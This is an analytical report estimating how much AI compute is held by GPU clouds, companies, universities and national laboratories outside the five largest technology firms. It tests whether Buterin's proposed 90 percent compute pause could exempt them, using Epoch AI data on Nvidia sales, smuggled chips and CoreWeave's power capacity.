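# AI computing power outside the largest technology companies and AI labs: GPU clouds, company clusters, universities and national laboratories

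## The holders in question and the proposed 90 percent cut

AI compute is the capacity of specialized computer chips to do the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Developers need it to train a model, by adjusting the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and to run the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's supply. The rest belongs to the AI developer xAI, to Chinese companies, and to smaller owners: cloud companies that rent out chips, firms with their own machines, universities and government laboratories.

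In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that the world build the ability to cut its available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, in case AI development turned dangerous. A 90 percent cut would leave a tenth of the world's compute running, so a pause could in principle exempt the smaller owners only if they hold no more than that tenth.

### Chips, clusters and H100-equivalents

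An ordinary processor works through a few instructions at a time, while an AI chip does thousands of multiplications and additions at once. This suits neural networks, which consist almost entirely of those operations. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games and which Nvidia now sells in versions for AI. Google designs the TPU, Amazon has Trainium, and Huawei makes the Ascend line in China.

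A cluster is a group of servers connected by a network fast enough for all their chips to share one job, such as training a large model. A data center is the building that supplies the electricity and cooling. One data center can house several clusters with different owners, and the company that owns the building doesn't have to own any of the chips in it. The industry calls chips on-premises when the organization using them owns them, whether they sit in its own building or in space it rents.

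Counting chips gives a poor picture of who has what, since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center GPU:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

Eight-bit operations use numbers of only eight binary digits, a low precision that is still enough for much AI work. For older chips that cannot calculate in 8-bit form, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. A university with 1,000 older chips that each run at a third of an H100's speed has about 333 H100e.

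H100e measures the most computing power a chip could deliver. Its actual performance also depends on its memory, network and software, and Epoch AI cautions that the rated speeds of Huawei's chips in particular may not match their real performance. H100e also doesn't account for how a holder has connected its chips. A hundred separate clusters of 100 H100s add up to 10,000 H100e, the same as one cluster of 10,000, but only the single cluster can use all of that computing power for one training run.

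### Who belongs to the mid-tier

The five American giants are the hyperscalers, the companies that lead the world in building data centers. A frontier lab is a developer of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A mid-tier holder is any other owner of data-center AI chips that is larger than an individual or a small office. The term is defined by exclusion to match the published estimates. After naming the largest owners, Epoch AI puts a "significant minority" of the world's compute under "Other", which covers several sorts of owner.

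- Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are other major ones, and there are at least dozens more. Epoch AI thinks they are most likely the most important owners after the hyperscalers.
- Enterprises and smaller AI companies buy their own chips to train or run models, often because they want more control or do not want their data on someone else's machines.
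- Research organizations such as the US national laboratories run large GPU clusters for scientific simulation as well as for AI. Universities belong here too.

Nvidia also reports sales to "sovereign AI" projects, its term for compute that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of the chips, so a sovereign project is often a government-backed neocloud. Counting sovereign projects as a separate kind of owner would therefore count some machines twice.

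Oracle is a borderline case. It uses its AI chips mainly to rent them out, as a large neocloud does, and not everyone counts it as a hyperscaler. This report does because Epoch AI's estimates group it with the other four. OpenAI gets much of its compute from Oracle, so moving Oracle into the mid-tier would add many machines that serve a frontier lab.

xAI would fit the mid-tier by size, since CoreWeave probably owned more compute than xAI did at the end of 2025. It counts as a frontier lab all the same. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted to AI development that owned most of the compute it used, and a pause meant to slow frontier development could hardly skip it. Tesla has ties to xAI through Elon Musk, but it is a carmaker that trains driving software on its own chips, so it goes with the enterprises.

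The large Chinese platforms, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, are not in the tier because they play much the same part in China that the hyperscalers play in the United States. Epoch AI puts all purchases by mainland Chinese customers into one category, just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, with no breakdown by buyer. A Chinese university or small Chinese cloud company meets the definition of a mid-tier holder, but nobody can separate its chips from that total using the published figures, which leaves a small gap in the count of mid-tier compute.

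### Owning chips and using them

All of these categories are based on who owns the chips, so when a lab runs its models on a cloud company's chips, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, although it planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

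The hyperscalers also rent compute. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, so a neocloud can own a chip that Microsoft rents and an AI developer uses. A rule that exempted neoclouds because they are small owners would also exempt whatever the largest companies and labs were running on neocloud machines.

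The mismatch also occurs in reverse. A university department that rents its chips from Amazon owns none by this count, but it would lose its compute if Amazon had to shut down. A policy that spares small owners would therefore not necessarily spare small users.

Epoch AI treats the company that effectively controls chips as their owner, without applying strict legal criteria. That company may share ownership of a cluster with outside investors or a data-center developer through a joint venture, or may have pledged its chips as collateral for a loan. For a pause, control is probably a better guide than legal ownership, because someone has to be able to turn the machines off.

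### Buterin's proposal

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) set out the compute cut as part of an answer to his critics. "d/acc" is his term for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, without concentrating power. People in AI safety had objected that this approach was too slow. They argued that if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three, the world also had to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin therefore asked what regulation he would support if the risk was high and the time left might be as short as five years.

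His first answer was legal liability for those who use, deploy or build AI that causes harm. His second was the compute cut, which he would favor if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He proposed holding the ability to make the cut in reserve, and imagined using it if there were warning signs that a near-superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risked catastrophe. He argued that this ability would burden developers little until it was used. The one or two years gained by using it would be very valuable, he thought, because people prepare much faster in an emergency than when they are complacent.

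Buterin proposed controlling hardware because rules about models go out of date. California's SB-1047 bill, the main American proposal of 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for about $6 million, and that OpenAI's o1 had shifted costs from training to inference. He expected a limit on compute to stay useful longer than a limit on training budgets, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on available compute through several generations of the technology. He thought that cutting the supply of compute by 90 to 99 percent, a factor of 10 to 100, could decide a fast contest between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it.

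He described two ways to do it. The simpler one, which he took from existing proposals, is to require owners to register their hardware and to verify where it is. Registration lets the authorities know where the machines are, but stopping them would also require a legal order to shut down.

The more advanced route builds the stop into the hardware. Manufacturers would fit each new industrial-scale AI machine with a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives a valid signature every week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the three would have no military ties. Any one body could start a pause by declining to sign. The signatures would be the same for every device, which makes it impractical to authorize one machine without authorizing all the others. Buterin wanted this because it makes exemptions for favored users difficult. He feared that an ordinary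 legal shutdown would end up exempting militaries, which he regarded as the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

The scheme covers hardware "that gets produced", but the chips already in data centers have no such module, a gap Buterin does not discuss. Until owners replaced those chips, a pause would have to rely on registration, inspection and legal orders to cover them.

He left out consumer hardware partly for political reasons. Covering everything would mean "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops" and harsh measures against small countries that refused to take part, and he considered both dystopian. A target of 90 to 99 percent makes them unnecessary. He argued that the weekly signature would help keep consumer hardware exempt, because having to go online every week is annoying enough that people would resist extending the rule to their own computers.

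So Buterin intended the last 1 to 10 percent for laptops and for countries outside the agreement, not as an allowance for deserving institutions. If universities or neoclouds are to keep running during a pause, their computing has to fit within the same 1 to 10 percent. He also gave no number of chips at which hardware becomes industrial-scale. A university's rack of H100s is plainly not consumer equipment, but it is far smaller than a hyperscaler's campus, and most of the mid-tier lies between the two.

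Buterin called both of his strategies flawed stopgaps. He wrote that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

### A pause button or a ban on building

Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025, after US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centers. According to Asianet News' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025), Buterin replied on X that policymakers and engineers should instead build a "pause button" able to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent if the risks became acute. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) adds that he again wanted to separate very large clusters from consumer-grade hardware. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported in November 2026 that Buterin also backs slowing the data-center race.

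Efforts to ban data center construction have since advanced further than the pause button. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal moratorium bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026). In July, New York became the first state to stop construction, with a one-year ban on data centers using 50 megawatts or more, as Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026) reported. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, and a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so 50 megawatts is enough for about 36,000 H100s. Such a ban exempts smaller sites and leaves every existing chip running, whereas a pause button works on chips already in use.

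David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, also argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that stopping AI requires targeting the chips. Buterin still objects to any plan that leaves a few trusted parties in charge. In 2025 he wanted limits that bind everyone equally, and in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he rejects a strategy in which safety-minded labs race ahead of the rest and then agree on a pause among themselves.

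David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking what data centers are doing are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and checking compliance by methods such as inspections and satellite imagery. Inspectors would need to know where the computers are, and a satellite can pick out a new hyperscale campus far more easily than a few racks in a university basement.

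Whether a 90 percent cut could exempt the mid-tier therefore depends on how much compute these holders own, compared with the 10 percent that would stay on, and on whether anyone can find them. Authorities would need to find them even if the plan is to exempt them, because a holder they don't know about keeps running whatever the rules are, and nobody can check what it does with its chips.

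## Estimating what the largest owners do not hold

Nobody publishes a count of the chips in university clusters, company server rooms and small clouds. The best substitute is to subtract the chips the biggest buyers own from all the AI chips manufacturers have sold. Epoch AI does this for the whole world and calls the remainder "Other". Errors in the estimates for the biggest buyers therefore affect this figure too. If Epoch AI credits Microsoft or Google with too many chips, "Other" is too small by the same amount.

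### From sales to owners

The first step is to estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold, using the data center revenue it reports every quarter and analysts' and journalists' estimates of the average chip price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the total at over 13 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

Most other manufacturers' chips are easy to assign to owners. Epoch AI assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, because it knows of no completed sales to outsiders through 2025. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. For AMD, it relies on the research firm Omdia, which estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, Microsoft about 30 percent and Oracle just over 10 percent. Epoch AI doubts that two buyers took 80 percent, so it treats those estimates as high and uses a range of 30 to 60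 percent for Meta's 2025 share. It assigns all of AMD's MI300A chips to "Other" because AMD designed that model mainly for scientific computing at places such as the US national laboratories.

Nvidia is the hard case, and it matters most because most of "Other" consists of Nvidia chips. The company doesn't publish a list of who bought what. In its earnings commentary, though, it often gives the share of data center revenue that came from its largest customers:

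| Quarter ending | Customers described | Share of data center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | about 45% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | just under 50% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers | slightly over 50% |

The last four rows show similar figures, but they don't all cover the same group of companies. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta has no cloud business, so the phrase excludes it, and half of revenue from the other four implies about 60 percent from all five. In the January 2026 quarter, Nvidia's finance chief specified that "hyperscalers" meant the top five customers, including Meta. The five companies' share had therefore fallen, and Nvidia said that its other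 customers had led the quarter's growth.

Nvidia also sells much of its hardware through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Epoch AI assumes that the disclosed shares count these sales under the final buyer. That is probably correct, since hyperscalers could hardly account for half of Nvidia's revenue through direct purchases alone when so much hardware passes through intermediaries.

Analysts have also estimated each company's share of the hyperscalers' half. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Google's parent, Alphabet. Omdia instead estimated how many chips each company bought in 2024, with Microsoft at 485,000, Meta at 224,000, Amazon at 196,000, Google at 169,000 and Oracle at 125,000. Epoch AI averages the two sources and converts the result to shares of Nvidia's data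 center revenue, which made up about 88 percent of its total. This gives Microsoft 21 percent, Meta 11 percent, and Amazon and Google 8 percent each.

Those figures describe 2024, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025. Epoch AI updates them using capital spending. If Meta had still accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's sales in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have been a shrinking share of its capital budget, which would be odd when AI was driving that budget's growth, so Epoch AI raises Meta's share to about 13 percent. Oracle's capital spending was about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, half of Meta's in 2025, which suggests about 6 percent of Nvidia's sales. But Oracle leases its buildings and puts most of its capital into equipment, so Epoch AI estimates 7 to 8 percent. It raises Amazon and Google to about 9 percent each to match what Nvidia disclosed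 about the large clouds. For the January 2026 quarter, Epoch AI scales down all five companies' shares so that they total 53 percent.

Epoch AI calls this "an exercise in reconciliation", and its estimates of the individual companies' shares are imprecise. It can't tell whether Google cut back on Nvidia chips as it built more of its own. This matters less for the mid-tier, because "Other" depends only on the five companies' combined share. If Google bought less than Epoch AI thinks and Microsoft bought that much more, "Other" stays the same. Nvidia's own statements limit how far the combined share can be wrong.

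### Correcting for cheaper chips

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because big buyers pay less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for Nvidia servers than two groups of neoclouds do. Let *P* be the full price, *d* the hyperscalers' discount and *h* their share of the market. The average price that an analyst sees is a mixture of the two prices:

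average price = *P* × [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)] = *P* × (1 − *h* × *d*)

Hyperscalers pay *P* × (1 − *d*). Dividing the average price by theirs gives the number of chips they get for each one that the average price would imply:

correction factor = (1 − *h* × *d*) / (1 − *d*)

If *h* is 50 percent and *d* is 5 percent, the factor is 0.975 / 0.95, or about 1.03. If *d* is 10 percent, it is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Buyers who supply half of Nvidia's revenue therefore own about 51 to 53 percent of its chips. The correction moves about 170,000 to 360,000 of Nvidia's 13 million H100e from the smaller owners to the hyperscalers.

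Epoch AI handles the remaining uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as a chip's average price or Meta's share, calculates how much each company owns, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the headline estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the interval. The intervals for different companies can overlap even when their order is clear, because a higher total for Nvidia raises every owner's number.

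### The shares at the end of 2025

Epoch AI reports that, by this method, the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Their share of Nvidia chips alone is lower, around 60 percent, mostly because Google has almost 4 million H100e of its own TPUs.

In its newsletter, Epoch AI put the five companies' share lower, at "about two-thirds", probably because of an error in the early data. On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". This in effect counted them twice and inflated both "Other" and the world total by about 1 million H100e, or around 5 percent of the world total. If the corrected total is about 20 million H100e, the five companies own about 14.2 million, which is 68 percent of the inflated total of 21 million and close to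 the newsletter's figure.

The same total of 20 million follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Google's 5 million H100e make up roughly a quarter of the world's compute. It allows a rough division of the whole:

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.2 | 71% |
| Chinese customers, excluding smuggled chips | 1.0 | 5% |
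| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 | 17% |

Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave's and xAI's holdings from the power capacity of their data centers, because there is better evidence for that than in Nvidia's accounts. Almost all of xAI's 550,000 H100e are at two sites around Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, 615,000 H100e, for what xAI used in December 2025, but using it instead would change little here. The Chinese total combines Huawei's chips with those that Nvidia and AMD legally sold to China.

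### Nvidia's customers in 2026

Epoch AI's figures for ownership shares stop at the end of 2025. The only figures for 2026 are Nvidia's sales, which the company now splits into "Hyperscale" and a second group for AI clouds, industry and enterprise. S&P Global (2026) reports that in the quarter to July, hyperscale customers brought in $48.7 billion and the second group brought in $40.3 billion, 45 percent of the total. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, splits this into $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion, or 44 percent, from the second group.

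In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had predicted slightly more, saying that customers other than hyperscalers would make up "roughly half" of its data center business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*). She said this group includes sovereign projects, regional neoclouds, companies' own sites and "air-gap" data centers, which have no connection to outside networks.

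Customers outside the hyperscale group account for 44 or 45 percent of Nvidia's current sales, while owners outside the big five held about 40 percent of its chips at the end of 2025, so their share of all Nvidia chips has probably risen a little since. It is less clear whether their share of the world's compute has risen, because Google and Amazon keep adding their own chips. Frontier labs have also started buying chips. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to receive about 600,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips in 2026, with the computing power of about 1.4 million H100e. That would lower the hyperscalers' share of compute without raising the mid-tier's.

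The new split also provides a check on Epoch AI's figures for 2025. The growth rates that S&P Global gives imply that hyperscale customers made up about 59 percent of data center revenue in the quarter to July 2025, very close to the 60 percent that Epoch AI inferred for the five companies. The same calculation for the quarter to October 2025, using secwatch.observer's growth rate of 195 percent for the second group, gives 69 percent. That is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia said about the following quarter, when hyperscaler revenue rose but made up only slightly over half of the total. In dollars, that share would be less than 69 percent of the previous quarter's revenue. Perhaps the new category is broader than the old one. If the 69 percent is correct for the five companies, "Other" is too large by at most about 400,000 H100e.

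### Chips smuggled into China

"Everyone else" in the table includes chips smuggled into China. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around this by selling servers to a front company in another country, which sends them on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e reached China this way in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These chips fall under "everyone else" because Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia had attributed none of them to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. Most seem to have passed through server makers or small Asian cloud companies.

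Epoch AI estimates the same flow from both ends. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or are missing, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting up to $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other rests on Bloomberg's reporting about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

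The total then depends on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters detect between 10 and 80 percent of it, with a middle value of 25 percent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Adjusted for false or exaggerated reports, the export-side estimate has a median of 530,000 H100e.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists found dozens of sellers, and Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 for 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports gives a median of 700,000. Epoch AI then combines this estimate with the export-side one, which gets more weight because the legal cases contain specific quantities.

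Two earlier estimates were lower but within the same range. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to cover both years and estimated 452,000 H100e. The three estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI also borrowed its seller model from Grunewald and Fist, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

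Subtracting the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e from "Everyone else" and adding CoreWeave gives the mid-tier about 3.6 million H100e, or 18 percent of the world's compute. Its share would be 13 percent at the high end of the smuggling interval and 20 percent at the low end. All three shares are above the 10 percent that would stay on under a 90 percent cut.

### Chips sold, chips running and chips scrapped

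Epoch AI mostly counts sales, and a chip can take months to get from a sale to a working cluster. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker that still has to assemble and ship the machine. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running 1.5 to 6 months after Nvidia books the revenue.

This matters because the market is growing quickly. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, nearly a quarter of everything it had sold since 2022. If buyers outside the five hyperscalers took 47 percent of those, up to 1.4 million H100e of their chips may have been in transit or in crates at the end of the year. A crude test is to exclude every chip that any manufacturer shipped in that quarter, about 4.5 million H100e in all. The mid-tier's share of the remainder is then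 about 14 percent, using the median smuggling estimate.

Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. Epoch AI leaves this unsold stock out of the ownership figures, so it does not inflate "Other".

Retired chips have the opposite effect, because a count of chips sold still includes those that have since broken down or been scrapped. This error is probably small for now. Most of the world's compute is less than two years old, and an older chip such as Nvidia's A100 counts for only about a third of an H100. The count also omits some chips, including the hundreds of thousands of processors that Meta has designed and deployed, because Epoch AI's dataset covers only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon.

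Epoch AI's informal definition of ownership probably adds little error, because a joint venture or a loan changes a chip's listed owner more often than it changes the tier that owner belongs to.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission is looking into Nvidia's accounting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage, its precise focus is unknown, and it may end without charges. If Nvidia had to restate its revenue, any method that estimates chip numbers from that revenue would need revising.

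### CoreWeave and the next fifteen

Epoch AI names no owner for roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, and thinks neoclouds may hold most of it. But it also repeats CoreWeave's claim that a third party had estimated CoreWeave to be larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If CoreWeave has 850,000 H100e, the next 15 have less than that between them. Neoclouds therefore seem too small to hold most of the unattributed compute, and it is unclear who has the rest.

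The claim is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's text, written in April 2026, says only that CoreWeave cited the estimate "recently". It doesn't name the third party or say whether "larger" refers to chips, electrical power or revenue. Epoch AI's own brief check does support the general picture, since Lambda and Nebius both have revenues that are small fractions of CoreWeave's. Suppose, then, that the claim is true and refers to chips:

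| Nvidia chips, end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Total sold | 13.0 |
| Five hyperscalers, at 60% | −7.8 |
| CoreWeave | −0.85 |
| xAI | −0.55 |
| Legal sales to China | −0.4 |
| **Unattributed remainder** | **3.4** |
| Smuggled to China, median estimate | −0.66 |
| Next 15 US and European neoclouds, at most | −0.85 |
| Tesla, September 2025 | −0.12 |
| **Still without an owner** | **about 1.8** |

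Uncertainty in the smuggling estimate alone means the last line could be anywhere from 0.8 million to 2.1 million. An error of one percentage point in the hyperscalers' share would change it by another 130,000.

Smaller American and European neoclouds can't easily account for a gap of 1.8 million H100e. If the next 15 hold less than 850,000 H100e together, they average under 57,000 each, and any company further down the list must be smaller than that. Even if further companies were that large, it would take more than 30 of them to fill the gap. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, but it would be very unusual for the 45th-largest company in a market to be about as big as the 5th.

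Neoclouds elsewhere are a better candidate, because the claim leaves them out. After subtracting the missing GPUs, Megaspeed had about 86,000 at its sites, equivalent to about 190,000 H100e if they were the same mix of models as the missing ones. That is more than three times the highest possible average for the next 15. Sovereign projects also support this. They made up 15 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue, which would amount to at most about 1.5 million H100e at normal prices. Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations, so some of these chips belong to European companies that may already be among the next 15, but the Canadian and Singaporean chips do not.

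Timing could account for much of the remaining difference. A third party comparing neoclouds would probably have looked at capacity already running, while the 13 million includes chips that Nvidia had only just sold. The remainder would include the 1.4 million H100e that smaller buyers may have been waiting for at the end of 2025, but such a comparison would not. Companies, laboratories and universities also bought some of the chips for themselves, so those are not in clouds.

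Together, these explanations are large enough to cover the gap, so CoreWeave's claim and Epoch AI's remainder can both be right. Many smaller owners could account for the gap without an undiscovered large one. Fifty owners with 20,000 H100e each would hold a million in total, and few of them would have reason to publish their holdings.

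## How much GPU cloud companies own

CoreWeave is the only large GPU cloud whose chip count outsiders can estimate with much confidence. Its business is almost entirely renting out AI computing, and as a listed company it regularly publishes how much electrical power its machines have. Epoch AI uses that figure to estimate the number of chips. The same method gives a rougher estimate for any other cloud that publishes how much power it has in operation.

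### From megawatts to chips

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The ordinary processors and memory in its server also use electricity, as do the cluster's network switches and storage. IT power is the total for all this equipment, excluding the building's cooling. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave reports IT power, as companies that house computing equipment usually do.

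When it applied to list its shares in March 2025, CoreWeave published both its GPU count and its power for three year-ends:

| End of year | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |

Dividing 360 MW by 250,000 GPUs gives 1,440 watts each. But the 2022 fleet was a mixture of weaker cards that averaged only 588 watts, and some of them may still have been running. Epoch AI therefore looks only at what CoreWeave added during 2024, which was 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW:

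290 million watts ÷ 197,000 GPUs = about 1,472 watts per GPU

Nearly all of these were H100s or H200s, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which made up 95 percent of the GPUs Nvidia sold that year. Both are rated at 700 watts, so the chip itself accounts for just under half of the power needed to run it. Epoch AI got almost the same total, 1,454 watts per GPU, by starting from the power of an H100 server and adding 14 percent for other equipment. That calculation doesn't use CoreWeave's figures, so the match is decent evidence that CoreWeave reports IT power.

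CoreWeave published how much power it had in 2025, but not how many GPUs. It had 420 MW at the end of March, 470 MW in June, 590 MW in September and 850 MW in December. By then it was installing Blackwells, the generation after Hopper, which need more power per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the two main models, the B200 and B300, need 2,080 and 2,258 watts per chip, and assumes CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China.

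Suppose, to take a made-up mix, that a fifth of the chips in a quarter were Hoppers and the rest were B200s. The average chip would need

0.2 × 1,472 + 0.8 × 2,080 = about 1,958 watts

and the 260 MW that CoreWeave added in the last quarter of 2025 would run about 133,000 GPUs. A Blackwell is worth roughly 2.5 H100e, so those GPUs would come to about 292,000 H100e.

The mix also depends on how long CoreWeave takes to install its GPUs, because Nvidia's sales were shifting toward Blackwells all year. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months in the first half of 2025, shrinking to about five weeks by the end of the year. GPUs cost $30,000 to $40,000 or more each, so a company growing this fast can hardly afford to keep a quarter's worth in storage. CoreWeave's managers also said they had installed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the buildings.

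Estimated this way, CoreWeave's running fleet at the end of 2025 was about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e. The roughly 247,000 GPUs it added that year were just under half of the fleet but supplied over 500,000 H100e, more than 60% of its computing power.

It also owned chips that it had not yet switched on. Epoch AI estimates these from CoreWeave's spending plans, which implied another 145 to 200 MW in the first quarter of 2026. With a five-week delay, CoreWeave would already have bought about 40 percent of the chips for that. This raises the total it owned to about 852,000 H100e. (The methodology gives the stored chips as 79,000 GPUs, but that is probably a slip. The totals with and without them differ by only about 23,000 GPUs.)

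### Checking the estimate against revenue and another site

The first cross-check compares the estimated fleet with CoreWeave's revenue. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave rented out Hoppers at $2 an hour and Blackwells at $3 an hour, and that customers paid for 80 percent of the available hours. On those assumptions, the fleet would have earned about $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. This makes a large error unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. If CoreWeave charged 10 percent more than Epoch AI assumed, it could have earned the same revenue with about 10 percent fewer chips.

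For the second cross-check, Epoch AI used the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI runs its models. It estimates that in March 2026 the site had 590 MW of IT power and about 510,000 H100e, or 864 H100e per MW. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would support about 734,000 H100e, 6 percent below the main estimate.

The closeness is partly luck, though. About half of CoreWeave's GPUs were Hoppers, which supply only about 680 H100e per MW. Abilene uses Blackwells, which should supply about 1,200 H100e per MW at 2,080 watts per chip. Its actual ratio is much lower, perhaps because some of its power capacity did not yet have chips installed. CoreWeave's ratio was higher than Abilene's, at 919 H100e per MW by Epoch AI's own estimate, although its older fleet should have made it lower.

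The 734,000 also falls outside Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the running fleet, which is 758,000 to 805,000 H100e. That interval is too narrow because it accounts for errors in Nvidia's sales, the installation delay and the power needs of Blackwells, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave's mix of chips differed from the average customer's. CoreWeave was offering Blackwell systems to customers by February 2025, very soon after Nvidia began selling them in volume. If it kept getting new chips earlier than most buyers, the estimate is too low.

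### CoreWeave in the third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave has roughly doubled in size since then. It had 1.5 GW running at the end of June, according to The Energy Mag, after adding nearly 500 MW in three months. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, puts it at over 1.7 GW at the end of September. That is about what CoreWeave had earlier expected to reach by December, and it now expects to end the year with over 1.85 GW. At Abilene's ratio:

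1,700 MW × 864 H100e per MW = about 1.5 million H100e

The ratio of computing power to electricity is the weak point of this calculation, because newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) estimates that a data center at Sines in Portugal had 32,000 H100e on 33 MW in July and projects 472,000 H100e on 233 MW for the third quarter of 2027. The ratio would more than double, presumably because the owner will fill the expansion with a later generation of chips.

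| Equipment | H100e per MW |
|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | about 680 |
| Abilene, March 2026 | 864 |
| CoreWeave's whole fleet, end of 2025 | 919 |
| Sines, July 2026 | 970 |
| CoreWeave's additions during 2025 | about 1,090 |
| Sines, projected for late 2027 | about 2,030 |

If the hardware CoreWeave switched on in 2026 was as efficient as what it added in 2025, its fleet would be about 1.7 million H100e instead of 1.5 million. CoreWeave has also started several racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, which would raise the estimate further.

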